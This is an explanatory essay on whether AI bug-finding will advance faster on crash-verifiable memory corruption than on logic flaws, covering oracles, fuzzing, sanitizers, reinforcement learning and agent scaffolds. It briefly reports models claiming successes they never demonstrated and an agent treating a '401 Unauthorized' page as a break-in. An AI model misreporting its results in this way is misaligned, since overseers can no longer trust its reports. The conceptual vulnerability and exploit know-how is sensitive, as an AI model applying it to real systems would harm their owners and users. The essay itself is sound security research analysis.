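# Will AI hacking ability grow unevenly across verifiable and unverifiable software bugs?

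## Software bugs, oracles and how AI agents are trained to find them

A software bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance, such as a misplaced button or a date in the wrong format, but a few let an outsider control the program or its data. Programmers look for these bugs to fix them, while criminals and intelligence services look for them to exploit them. In the past few years, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have become good enough at reading and running code that people can use them to look for these bugs too.

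Some software bugs crash a program as soon as someone triggers them, while others leave it running normally but doing something that only a person who knows the program's purpose would recognise as wrong. Whether AI systems will improve at the same pace on both kinds may depend on how a tester or a training process can detect the bug.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is, roughly, a bug that matters for security. Official definitions vary, and the *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists well over a dozen. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, defines the term on its *Vulnerability* page as any conditions that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters because programmers never write down many of the rules their programs depend on. A rule that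 should always hold in a program is called an invariant. For example, most shops have the invariant that a customer's order never has a negative total, but it may appear nowhere in the shop's code or documents.

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to get the attacker something, such as other people's messages or control of the machine. A proof of concept is an input or script that only has to demonstrate the bug, perhaps by crashing the program. The security firm VulnCheck ranks both on a scale that runs from no known public exploit, through proof of concept, to an exploit ready for use in attacks.

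Finding a bug means locating the faulty code. Confirming it means showing that the fault is real and that an input can reach it. Exploiting it means using it to build an attack. A confirmed bug can still be hard to exploit. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that the company's Mythos Preview model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on. A specially built video confirmed the flaw by making the decoder write outside its own memory and crash. However, an attacker would control only a few misplaced bytes, and the researchers thought a working exploit would be hard to build.

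A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. Exploits are also useful to defenders because, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out, attempting one helps to show whether a repair fixed the vulnerability.

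### A buffer and a shop

Suppose a program displays photographs with captions. It sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for each caption and copies the caption in from the photo file one byte at a time until the caption ends, without checking its length. If a caption is 20 bytes long, the last four bytes overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the buffer. MITRE, the organisation that runs the public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes such a bug as writing past the end of the intended buffer and gives "memory corruption" as another name for it. Strictly, a bug that only reads memory outside the buffer is a memory-safety error and not corruption, because it alters nothing. Here, "memory corruption" includes both kinds, meaning any bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch.

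What a tester sees depends on what lay next to the buffer. Suppose it was a pointer, a number the program uses to find another piece of its memory. If the stray bytes turn it into an invalid address, the operating system kills the program when it next follows the pointer, and the tester sees a crash. But the stray bytes may happen to form a valid address. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) explains that the program might then run to its end and return a wrong result, so a tester who watches only for crashes would miss the bug.

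Suppose an online shop sells mugs at $20 and a customer enters a quantity of −3. The shop calculates a total of −$60 and passes it to the routine that charges the customer's card, so the shop pays the customer $60. MITRE's *CWE-1284* uses nearly the same example, and real shops have had the bug. Shopizer, an open-source shop program, accepted negative quantities and produced negative order totals until version 2.11.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11007* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The fix was a server-side check that changes any negative quantity to 1.

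A logic flaw is a bug in which the program runs normally but breaks a rule about what it should allow or compute. Carlini and colleagues describe such flaws as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. The mug shop's −$60 order is one example. The page loads, the arithmetic is correct, the database stores the order, and the tester sees a confirmation. The same −$60 would be correct in the accounts if it were a refund for three returned mugs.

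Both programmers made much the same mistake by trusting a number that came from outside the program. MITRE's entry on unchecked quantities covers both lengths and prices, and its real cases include a JavaScript engine in which a missing length check led to a buffer overflow. The caption bug differs from the mug bug in what the unchecked number affects.

### Oracles, fuzzing and sanitizers

An oracle is a procedure that decides whether a run of a program shows a bug. It can be a person watching the screen, but testers prefer a program because it can judge millions of runs. The standard automatic oracle counts a run as a bug if the operating system kills the program. It needs no instrumentation of the program under test, since operating systems already let another program catch such events. It is also generic, meaning that it needs no knowledge of what the tested program is for. *Mutation Analysis*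 (2022), a paper on measuring how good fuzzers are, uses the term "implicit oracles" for a similar idea, rules about the valid state of programs in general.

An application-specific oracle relies on the rules of one particular program. For the mug shop, it might flag every order with a total below zero unless the order is a return, so whoever writes it has to know about returns. Testers sometimes compare against a second program instead of writing out the rules. If two programs implement the same specification, such as two readers of one file format, a tester can give both the same input, and if their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong.

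Fuzzing depends on oracles more heavily than any other technique. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on generated inputs, many of them malformed, while an oracle checks each run. The fuzzer usually starts from a few valid inputs, alters them at random, and saves any input that triggers the oracle. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating this work, describes this as the fuzzer learning the structure of valid inputs step by step.

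This works well on the photo program. Eventually a random change makes a caption long enough to crash the program, and the file that the fuzzer saves is a proof of concept. On the shop, a fuzzer that tries random numbers in the quantity box would enter a negative one almost at once. The shop would accept the order without crashing, and the fuzzer would go on to the next input without recording that it had triggered a bug. *Orion* concludes that testers should aim fuzzers at code where an invalid state can cause an observable failure.

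Memory corruption does not always cause a crash, so testers add a sanitizer, a tool built into a test version of a program that stops the run and reports an error when the program misuses memory. The best known, AddressSanitizer, puts forbidden zones around the program's buffers, keeps a map of which addresses the program may use, and checks memory accesses against that map. In the photo program, the seventeenth byte of the caption falls in a forbidden zone, so the run stops before the damage can spread. The report gives the kind of error, the size of the access, whether it was a read or a write, the line of code responsible, and where the program reserved the buffer. The tool detects even tiny errors. Microsoft illustrates its version with a program that copies ten bytes into a nine-byte buffer, an overflow that could easily cause no visible harm in an ordinary run.

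According to the *AddressSanitizer* page of the Clang compiler's manual, the tool typically makes a program run half as fast, and developers should not ship it in finished products. The page also advises them to look again at any report that seems to be a false alarm, because it is most likely real. Manès and colleagues note that the tool catches many but not all unsafe memory accesses, and it can only report an access that happens during the run. Other sanitizers detect other general faults, such as two parts of a program writing to the same memory at once, but none of them would flag the mug order.

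A crash or a sanitizer report can be called a crash signal. It is one kind of confirmable signal, which is a reliable yes or no on whether an attempt succeeded, obtained automatically by running something.

### Reinforcement learning

A language model learns to find bugs through training, which sets the model's weights, the very large set of adjustable numbers that make it up. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, much of it source code. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

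Suppose the task is to produce a file that makes the photo program misuse its memory. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The checker, an ordinary program, runs each submitted file against a version of the photo program with AddressSanitizer built in. It gives 1 for a memory-error report and 0 for anything else. Two attempts score 1. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that those two attempts become slightly more probable and the other six slightly less. In its simplest form the rule for each attempt is:

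change in weights = α × (R − b) × ∇ log p

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the group's average score (0.25), and p is the model's probability of producing that attempt. The gradient ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to raise p, and α is a small step size. R − b is +0.75 for each of the two successes and −0.25 for each of the six failures, so the update makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. AI labs use more elaborate versions and repeat the process over many tasks.

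If all eight attempts fail, every R − b in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so tasks have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. The algorithm also uses only the score, not the reasons behind it, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful deduction, and a checker that makes mistakes will sometimes reinforce a wrong attempt.

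AI models can learn to find bugs without being trained specifically to do so. In Anthropic's own account, Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming follows the same loop, often with a program's existing tests as the checker.

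### One agent at work

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its attempts and filters its reports. A model that acts through such tools is an agent. Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero built Naptime, an early scaffold for finding bugs, with four tools: a browser for source code, a place to run Python scripts, a debugger for watching the target program, and a reporter for claiming success. A separate controller checked each claim, typically by seeing whether the program crashed.

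With twenty attempts at each of a set of buffer-overflow puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 out of 1 when the researchers asked only for an answer and 1.00 when it worked inside the Naptime scaffold. Naptime's tools may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also forbade the model to write out any reasoning when they asked only for an answer.

Anthropic's 2026 scaffold is simpler. To search the photo program for bugs, it would open a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, that holds the program and its source code. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. The file that reads captions gets a 5 because it handles raw data from strangers, so an agent starts there, with a short prompt that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability.

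The agent reads the code and picks out the 16-byte buffer and the copying loop with no upper limit. The bug is still a guess, because another part of the program might reject long captions before they reach the loop. The agent writes a script that builds a photo file with a 20-byte caption and runs the program on it. The program rejects the file because the script left an old value in a field that gives the file's length. The agent reads the error message, corrects the script and runs it again, and this time AddressSanitizer stops the program and prints its report. The agent writes up the bug with steps for reproducing the crash and attaches the photo file as a proof of concept. A final agent then reads the write-up and checks that the bug is real and interesting, which weeds out genuine but trivial faults. Professional human reviewers check the most serious reports before Anthropic contacts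 the people who maintain the software.

The agent could do most of the same things with the mug shop. It could read the checkout code, see that nothing rejects a negative number, order −3 mugs in a test copy of the shop and get a total of −$60. But the run would end normally, with no report from AddressSanitizer, so the agent, and then the reviewers, would have to judge whether a shop should allow this. Carlini and colleagues describe the same problem in their searches for logic flaws, where they can no longer validate the model's findings almost perfectly.

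## The argument for uneven growth and what it predicts

The argument that AI hacking ability will grow unevenly starts from the difference between the caption bug, which a run of the program confirms, and the mug bug, which someone has to judge. It has four premises:

1. Classes of bugs differ in how cheaply a machine can confirm that an attempt succeeded. Memory corruption has the crash signal, and most logic flaws have nothing like it.
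2. Training works best on tasks where a machine can confirm success.
3. Search by a trained agent also works best where the agent can confirm success, because it can try many ideas and keep the ones that work.
4. Skill that a model gains on confirmable bugs carries over only partly to other bugs.

If all four hold, AI systems pull ahead on memory corruption and lag on logic flaws.

The argument needs separate premises for training and search because a crash signal can help at both stages. Training changes a model's weights, while search uses a model whose weights stay fixed. Even if everything a model learned from memory bugs also made it better at logic flaws, an agent would still search for memory bugs more efficiently, because it can use crashes to check each idea as it tries it.

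### Verifier's law and Heelan's two conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a neural network learns most when training can make many updates to its weights and each update carries a lot of information, which requires a quick and reliable checker. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

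Wei's main evidence is that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because a set of benchmarks with hardly any unverifiable tasks cannot show that AI improves more slowly on them. His other example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. It works on one problem at a time, so it is a better example of search than of training.

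Security researcher Sean Heelan applied a similar idea to search in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), which he wrote after his agents had built more than 40 exploits for a flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter. He argued that the number of hackers a state or criminal group employs will soon matter less than how many tokens it can afford. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token.

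Heelan sets two conditions for a hacking task to reach this point. An agent must be able to search the possible solutions without human help, which requires somewhere to run its attempts, suitable tools and enough basic competence to learn from the results. It must also be able to verify its solution quickly, accurately and without human help. He adds that one wrong move inside a live network can end an attacker's search. He calls exploit development the ideal case. An exploit lets its user do something the program should forbid, so the checker only has to see whether that thing happened.

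The mug shop meets the search condition, since an agent can place as many orders as it likes in a test copy, but it fails the verification condition because someone has to know what the shop should forbid. In Heelan's experiment, it was obvious what should be forbidden. The interpreter had no normal way to open a network connection, so any connection that arrived proved that the exploit worked.

### The five conditions applied to two bugs

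Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. One is objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. When AddressSanitizer stops the photo program, there is little room for dispute. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs an earlier model found were real. An outsider has no such standard for judging the shop. Most people would call −$60 for mugs a mistake, but only the owner knows whether a customer may combine two discount codes.

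Checking should also be fast, which Wei puts at a few seconds, and scalable, so that many checks can run at once. One run of the photo program takes seconds, and a lab can run thousands of copies in parallel. Placing the mug order is just as quick, but a person may have to judge the result. For one batch of bug reports, Anthropic sent the highest-priority bugs to three human experts and discarded any bug that one of them was unsure about. Review averaged one hour per bug, which is too slow for scoring attempts in a training run.

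Wei's next property is low noise, which means the check closely tracks the quality of the solution. The caption bug does less well here, because a memory-error report proves that a bug exists but not that it matters. Anthropic had its model criticise, de-duplicate and re-rank the crashes it found, since not every crash points to a severe vulnerability. For the shop, a lab could replace the human judge with a second language model, which would be fast and scalable but noisy. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026), David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who builds training tasks for hacking, reports that models readily claim successes they have not demonstrated. He considers a language model a poor substitute for checking the outcome.

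The last property is a continuous reward, which lets the trainer rank attempts. Checking for a crash gives only a yes-or-no result, but researchers have built finer scales for memory bugs. Carlini and colleagues grade crashes on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next, and Brumley describes ExploitBench, a benchmark with 16 steps. Wei treats this property as the least essential, because a trainer can average yes-or-no results over many examples. A scale for the shop could count the dollars lost, but only after someone decided the order was wrong.

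Most of the shop's difficulties arise because the owner hasn't written down the rule. With a written rule, an application-specific oracle could check thousands of orders in seconds. Wei makes the same point about mathematics, where preparing an answer key makes a slow check trivial. How verifiable a bug is therefore depends partly on how much work someone has done beforehand, so the premise that bug classes differ in verifiability describes current practice more than the bugs themselves.

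### Offence, defence and logic flaws

Writers on security mostly use Wei's law to compare attackers with defenders. In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, Sergej Epp argues that attackers have a ready-made check, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defenders have to pick a few real attacks out of many false alarms. He contrasts a Google system for reconstructing intrusions from logs, which reached about 12% precision (the share of its claims that were right), with a Microsoft system for classifying Windows drivers, which reached 98%. He credits the difference to Microsoft's automatic checks, but the two systems did different jobs, and classifying drivers may be easier than reconstructing an intrusion.

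In *The verification asymmetry*, Hamidreza Saghir (2026) explains the contrast by noting that one working example proves an attacker's claim that a vulnerability exists, while no finite number of checks can prove a defender's claim that no attack has got through.

The mug bug does not fit neatly on either side. By Saghir's reasoning, one example should be enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, but the −$60 order proves nothing to a checker without the shop's rules. Other logic flaws fit Epp's account better. If a flaw lets a stranger log in as the administrator, the attacker's success is nearly as easy to confirm as a crash, so the argument should apply to some logic flaws more than others.

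Anthropic's researchers come closest to applying the argument explicitly to logic flaws. Carlini and colleagues say they focused on memory-safety violations partly because these are "particularly easy to verify." Anthropic's account of another bug hunt gives the same reason and contrasts memory corruption with logic errors. Both support the premise that machines can confirm some classes of bugs more easily than others, but they explain why the researchers chose their targets and do not forecast how fast models will improve.

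In his talk, Brumley says that hacking suits reinforcement learning because so many of its steps have an observable success condition. In *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, an interview with Brumley, Pandagle lists as a takeaway that flaws in an app's intent are hard to detect because they depend on the app's purpose as well as its code. If both points are right, these logic flaws lack the observable success condition that makes hacking suitable for training.

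### Doubts about carry-over

The premise that skill carries over only partly is the easiest for sceptics to challenge. If Mythos Preview's hacking ability emerged from general improvements, as Anthropic says, the same improvements should help with logic flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that the model also found many logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, and that it reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats skill at understanding and writing code as translating straightforwardly into finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

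This evidence is limited because "reliably" is judged by the weaker checks available for logic flaws. General training in code also uses confirmable signals, such as a program's tests, so it may favour whatever most resembles passing a test. But a model can learn what a login page is for by reading about login pages, which requires no checker.

Models could also be better at finding memory corruption because they have read more about it, rather than because it is easier to confirm. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* claims that a model's weights already hold all the documented bug classes, and that models are very good at matching code against them. Its examples, such as stale pointers and type confusion, come mostly from memory corruption. Security researchers have catalogued those patterns for decades, but nobody has catalogued the unwritten rules of each business. If this explains the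 lead, better checkers for logic flaws would help less than the argument implies.

### Constant lag, slower growth and a lasting ceiling

"Uneven" growth can mean a constant lag, slower growth or a lasting ceiling. To compare them, suppose we measure skill by the longest job, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose also that AI systems start at one hour on memory bugs and that this length doubles every four months, numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy.

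If the lag is constant, skill on logic flaws also doubles every four months but stays eight months behind skill on memory bugs. Eight months is two doublings, so skill on memory bugs is always four times as high. After 24 months, it is 64 hours for memory bugs and 16 hours for logic flaws. The difference in hours keeps growing, but the lag stays at eight months, with logic flaws reaching 64 hours at month 32.

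Under slower growth, skill on both kinds of bug starts at one hour, but skill on logic flaws doubles only every eight months. In 24 months, skill on memory bugs doubles six times and skill on logic flaws three times, for 64-fold and 8-fold growth. The ratio between them doubles every eight months. Skill on logic flaws reaches 64 hours at month 48, two years after skill on memory bugs does, and the delay lengthens with each further doubling.

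Under a lasting ceiling, skill on logic flaws stops improving at some level while skill on memory bugs keeps improving. In the table below, the two grow together until month 12, and then skill on logic flaws stays at eight hours.

| Hours of expert work | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Logic flaws, constant lag | 0.25 | 2 | 16 | 128 |
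| Logic flaws, slower growth | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 22.6 |
| Logic flaws, lasting ceiling | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At month 24, slower growth and the lasting ceiling give the same result, 64 hours against 8. Someone who tested models only then could not tell whether they were still slowly getting better at finding logic flaws or had stopped improving a year earlier.

Which of these happens depends largely on how much skill carries over from confirmable tasks to logic flaws. Suppose that models improve on logic flaws only through this carry-over. If each doubling of ability on memory bugs brings a full doubling on logic flaws, the two grow in step, though logic flaws could still lag by a constant amount because the crash signal helps models search for memory bugs. If it brings half a doubling, ability on logic flaws doubles every eight months instead of every four. If carry-over runs out at some level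 of difficulty, ability on logic flaws stops improving there.

The sources lean towards different outcomes. Under Wei's law, ease of training is proportional to verifiability, which fits slower growth on unverifiable bugs. Saghir writes that without an easy-to-run verifier, progress "stalls regardless of how large the model is", which describes a lasting ceiling, although he is writing about defence. Anthropic's account, in which skills emerge from general improvement, fits a constant lag best because it gives no reason for the two growth rates to differ.

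### Observations that would tell them apart

The most useful measurement is how many months AI performance on logic flaws lags behind performance on memory bugs. For each new model's score on logic flaws, a researcher would look up when an earlier model first reached the same score on memory bugs of similar difficulty. A stable delay suggests that performance on logic flaws is following the same path as performance on memory bugs, only later. A lengthening delay suggests that it is growing more slowly. If scores on logic flaws stay flat over several model generations while scores on memory bugs rise, that is evidence of a ceiling on logic flaws.

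The test must also be hard enough that current models score well below the maximum. In Brumley's figures, GPT-5.5 and Mythos each triggered 39 of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. A better model could add only two more, so logic flaws would seem to catch up on such a test even if the real gap were growing. Counts of bugs found in real software are also a poor guide. When researchers look mainly for memory corruption because it is easy to check, they will mostly find memory corruption.

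Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of several models on logic flaws alone. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one of 21 known flaws, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have remembered some of them from training, but scores also rose on the nine flaws that no model recognised, where Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Skill on logic flaws therefore kept growing after Opus 4.5. However, the test had no matching set of memory bugs, so it cannot show whether skill on logic flaws trails skill on memory bugs by a constant lag or grows more slowly.

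The same study suggests where progress might stop. Given only the source code, Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 flaws by reviewing it. It found 20 when the researchers also told it the rule that had been broken. The grader scored its attempts only after each run had ended, so the model gained from knowing the rule and being able to test its ideas against it. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a blog post from Imperial College London, raises the question of whether the obstacle in such work is the scale of the model or the quality of the oracle. Repeating both versions of Anthropic's test on each new generation of models would help to answer that. If models stop improving without the rule but keep improving with it, the limit is their ability to work out what a program is supposed to do.

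## What makes a class of bugs verifiable

The first premise in the argument for uneven growth is about how easily a machine can confirm a bug, not whether the bug involves memory. The memory corruption in the photo program was easy to confirm and the logic flaw in the mug shop was hard, but some memory corruption never produces a crash signal, and some logic flaws have a check almost as good as AddressSanitizer.

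### Four questions about a check

The usefulness of a check that will be run millions of times depends mostly on whether it works on any program, how often it raises false alarms, which bugs it misses, and how much compute each attempt takes.

AddressSanitizer does well on all four, though it is not perfect on any. It works on any C or C++ program that a tester can rebuild with the tool switched on. False alarms are rare. *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, gives the low rate as one reason for the tool's popularity, and Carlini and colleagues had not encountered any false positives in their search of FFmpeg. Model reports in general are less reliable. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the candidate bugs that Mythos Preview reported across 281 open-source projects, and 1,726 (90.8%)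 were real. The two sets of bugs may differ in other ways too, so the crash signal may not explain the whole gap.

*Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) lists several kinds of bugs that AddressSanitizer misses. It does not detect when a program reads memory it never initialized. It can also miss a write that jumps over the forbidden zone beside a buffer and lands in another valid buffer. To catch stale pointers, it keeps freed memory out of use for a while, but the holding area can fill up, and then some stale pointers go undetected.

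Each attempt costs little, since the tool slows a program by only 73% on average, according to Manès and colleagues.

### Three tiers of rules

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a benchmark of business-logic vulnerabilities. The paper sorts vulnerabilities into three tiers by how specific the broken rule is to one application. The lowest tier covers the rules of the language runtime, which manages a program's memory and threads. For example, the rule against writing past the end of a buffer applies to every program.

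The middle tier consists of rules about components that many programs share, such as databases, file systems and shells (programs that run typed commands). An injection flaw breaks one of these rules by letting an outsider's text run as a command. If the mug shop pasted customers' search text straight into a database query, a customer could type a command that the database would run. Hardly any program should allow this, so a machine can confirm the flaw without knowing what the program is for.

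One way to verify a bug is to set up a listener, a small server that waits for incoming connections, and see whether the target sends it an unguessable code that the tester created. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) used such codes to build a separate check for each thing an attacker might gain, such as running code or reading a file. They report that the check for running code can confirm nine of the ten kinds of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025. Three of the nine are memory errors.

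If nothing contacts the listener, the tester learns little, because a firewall may have blocked the connection. Shakevsky and colleagues note that, in general, a rejected proof shows only that that one proof failed. Their checks also leave out cross-site scripting, an injection flaw that runs code in a visitor's browser. Each check needs a running copy of the target, but one copy can be used to check many candidate bugs. Their scan of 50 projects cost $2,828 and produced 510 accepted proofs, or about $5.50 each.

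The highest tier holds the application's own policy about its users, its resources and the order in which things should happen, such as the mug shop's rule about negative quantities. A 2026 survey, *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, concludes that generic checks cannot detect many of the flaws that matter most in practice, including login bypasses and business-logic flaws. It compared twelve testing systems that adapt to feedback, and only two used a check designed for security.

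### The Graylog token

Yang and colleagues use a flaw in Graylog, an application for collecting and searching computer system logs, to show why the highest tier is difficult. In versions 6.2.0 to 6.2.3, a user with the limited role of Reader could create an access token for an administrator. Programs present access tokens in place of passwords, so whoever holds this one can act as the administrator.

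Readers may create tokens, but only for their own accounts. Each token request names the account that will own the token. The faulty code looked up that owner, then checked only whether the caller had permission to create tokens. Readers do, so the server created the token. It should have checked whether the caller could create a token for that owner.

Consider three requests to the faulty server:

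| Caller | Owner of the new token | Server's reply | Allowed by Graylog's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Reader | Success, with a token | Yes |
| Administrator | Administrator | Success, with a token | Yes |
| Reader | Administrator | Success, with a token | No |

A checker can pick out the third request only by looking at the caller and the token's owner together, and only if it has the rule that connects them. The replies don't distinguish it, because all three report success. Neither the caller nor the owner is enough alone, because a Reader also sent the first request, which was legitimate, and an administrator also owns the token from the second. AddressSanitizer would report nothing, because the server uses its memory correctly throughout.

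Yang and colleagues built a checker that records who sent each request and who owns the resulting token. It fires only if an unauthorised caller obtains a real token for someone else. They confirmed that it fires on the faulty version, but not on the repaired one or when users create tokens for themselves. They reviewed every experimental run and found no wrong results from this checker or the others in the benchmark, though they caution that this does not prove there are none.

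Once written, the Graylog check raises about as few false alarms as AddressSanitizer and takes about as little computation per attempt, but it works on only one operation in one application. The researchers also had help from the published advisory and the patch, which appear only after someone has found the bug.

The test of 21 known logic flaws in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) relied on the same hindsight. Help Net Security explains that the grader gave credit when an input produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions of a program. This comparison doesn't work for bugs that haven't been fixed.

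### An effect and a forbidden effect

To confirm a bug, a checker has to establish that an effect occurred and that the program's rules forbid it. In the Graylog case, the effect is a token that belongs to an administrator. Any machine that can read the server's records can detect the token, but the rule that forbids it is much harder to obtain.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, put the distinction in mathematical form. Access control is the part of a program that decides who may do what. Let q be a request to the application, P(q) the answer that its designers intended, and P_impl(q) the answer that the code gives, where each answer is either "allow" or "deny". The application has an access-control flaw if at least one request satisfies

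P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow.

A tester can find P_impl(q) by sending the request. P(q) is mostly known only to the designers, who rarely document the policy. Liu and colleagues note that the source code is often the only real specification. In those cases, the tester has no independent specification to check the code against.

Whether one user should see another's data also depends on the application. The study includes BookWyrm, a social site for readers, where users are meant to see what others have read, and OpenEMR, a medical records system, where seeing another patient's file would be a serious breach.

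A machine can observe the effect of an access control bug very precisely. Liu and colleagues plant a unique, unguessable marker in the victim's record and check whether it appears in the response to the attacker. They check the database for unauthorised changes, because a server's response often doesn't show what it changed. They reject an older method that measures how similar two responses are, because it raises too many false alarms.

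Without such a check, an AI agent can misjudge even the effect of its attack. In one run described by Yang and colleagues, an agent took the standard web status code for success as proof that it had broken in, although the page itself said "401 Unauthorized".

Some access rules are common enough to check without a written policy. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) defines seven such checks for web interfaces, including checks for changes made by anonymous users and for pages that are hidden but still reachable. These checks rely on most applications having the same access rules, so a site that invites strangers to post comments might well be wrongly flagged for allowing anonymous changes.

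The same problem arises with server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send a request to an address the outsider chooses, such as a machine inside a company's private network. A listener can confirm that the server sent the request. But some servers are meant to fetch addresses that strangers supply, for instance to preview a link in a chat, and for them a request is a bug only if it goes to an address that should be off limits.

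People can disagree about the rule even when the effect is dramatic. Many projects never defined which users they trust, so Shakevsky and colleagues had a language model infer this from the documentation. They warn that maintainers sometimes dismiss a real vulnerability as outside what they promised to protect, while attackers keep using it.

Memory corruption mostly avoids this problem. The rule against writing outside a buffer is the same in every program, so confirming that a write went outside its buffer also confirms that it broke the rule. The bug may still be of little use to an attacker, as Shakevsky and colleagues note about a program that reads one byte too many.

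### Memory errors that never crash

Suppose the photo program keeps a record for each photo, with 16 bytes for the caption followed by one byte that marks the photo as private. A 17-byte caption overwrites that mark, and the private photo becomes public. This is the same kind of memory corruption as before, but nothing crashes. AddressSanitizer will probably not report the error either, because it puts its forbidden zones around the whole record, not between the fields inside it. A tester would need an application-specific oracle, such as a test that private photos stay private.

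According to *MallocSan* (2026), memory errors can also expose secrets or get around a program's logic. Other tools close some of the gaps but have drawbacks. MemorySanitizer looks for reads of memory the program never initialized, but *SoK* notes that testers have to rebuild the entire program with it, including every library, to avoid false alarms.

SoftBound, used with its companion CETS, attaches the limits of each buffer to the pointers that refer to it. Manès and colleagues say this combination could in theory detect every memory error of the common kinds. But in the tests reported in *PACSan* (2022), the actual software raised many false alarms and missed many errors. The sanitizer proposed in that paper still misses overflows inside a single record.

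A logic flaw can also produce a crash. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark built from real security bugs, includes cases where a browser's JavaScript engine translates a script into the wrong machine instructions. The mistranslation is a logic flaw, but a tester may see a crash if the wrong instructions misuse memory.

### Theft from a smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Many thefts from smart contracts exploit logic flaws. The contract runs normally, as the mug shop did when it paid out $60, but its code lets a stranger withdraw more than they are owed.

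Bugs that let an attacker steal from a smart contract are verifiable because the blockchain records every balance in a standard form. A checker can compare the attacker's balance before and after an attempt on any contract, without learning how the contract works. The amount stolen also gives a continuous score. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), a study of AI-written exploits for smart contracts, notes that a working exploit both confirms a vulnerability and helps gauge its severity.

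A rising balance doesn't prove an attack, because it can also come from legitimate activity, such as withdrawing savings or buying cheaply on one exchange and selling on another. *CyberChainBench* (2026) deals with this when it tests repairs to contracts. It replays the original attack, which must now fail or earn less than 1% of what it first earned, and past legitimate transactions, which must all still work as before.

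Liu and colleagues pair their tests the same way, because some patches for web applications stop an attack by refusing access to everyone. In both cases, someone has to know which past requests were legitimate.

The balance check also misses flaws that do not pay the attacker, such as one that locks other people's money in the contract forever. For theft, though, the rule that strangers should not leave with money they are not owed is nearly universal. A shop could apply a similar rule by flagging any customer who ends the day with more of the shop's money than they paid in, with exceptions for refunds and prizes. But the mug bug is hard to verify partly because shops keep their accounts in thousands of different ways.

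### Wrong answers, weak secrets and bad designs

Four other classes do not fit neatly into the three tiers, because the tiers describe only how general the broken rule is.

Testers usually check for wrong numerical output by comparing it with the output of a second program. According to *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026), this gives precise verdicts when a trusted second program exists, but many projects have nothing to compare against. The comparison also misses any mistake that both programs share. Some testing tools instead record a program's current behavior and flag any later change, so they miss existing faults.

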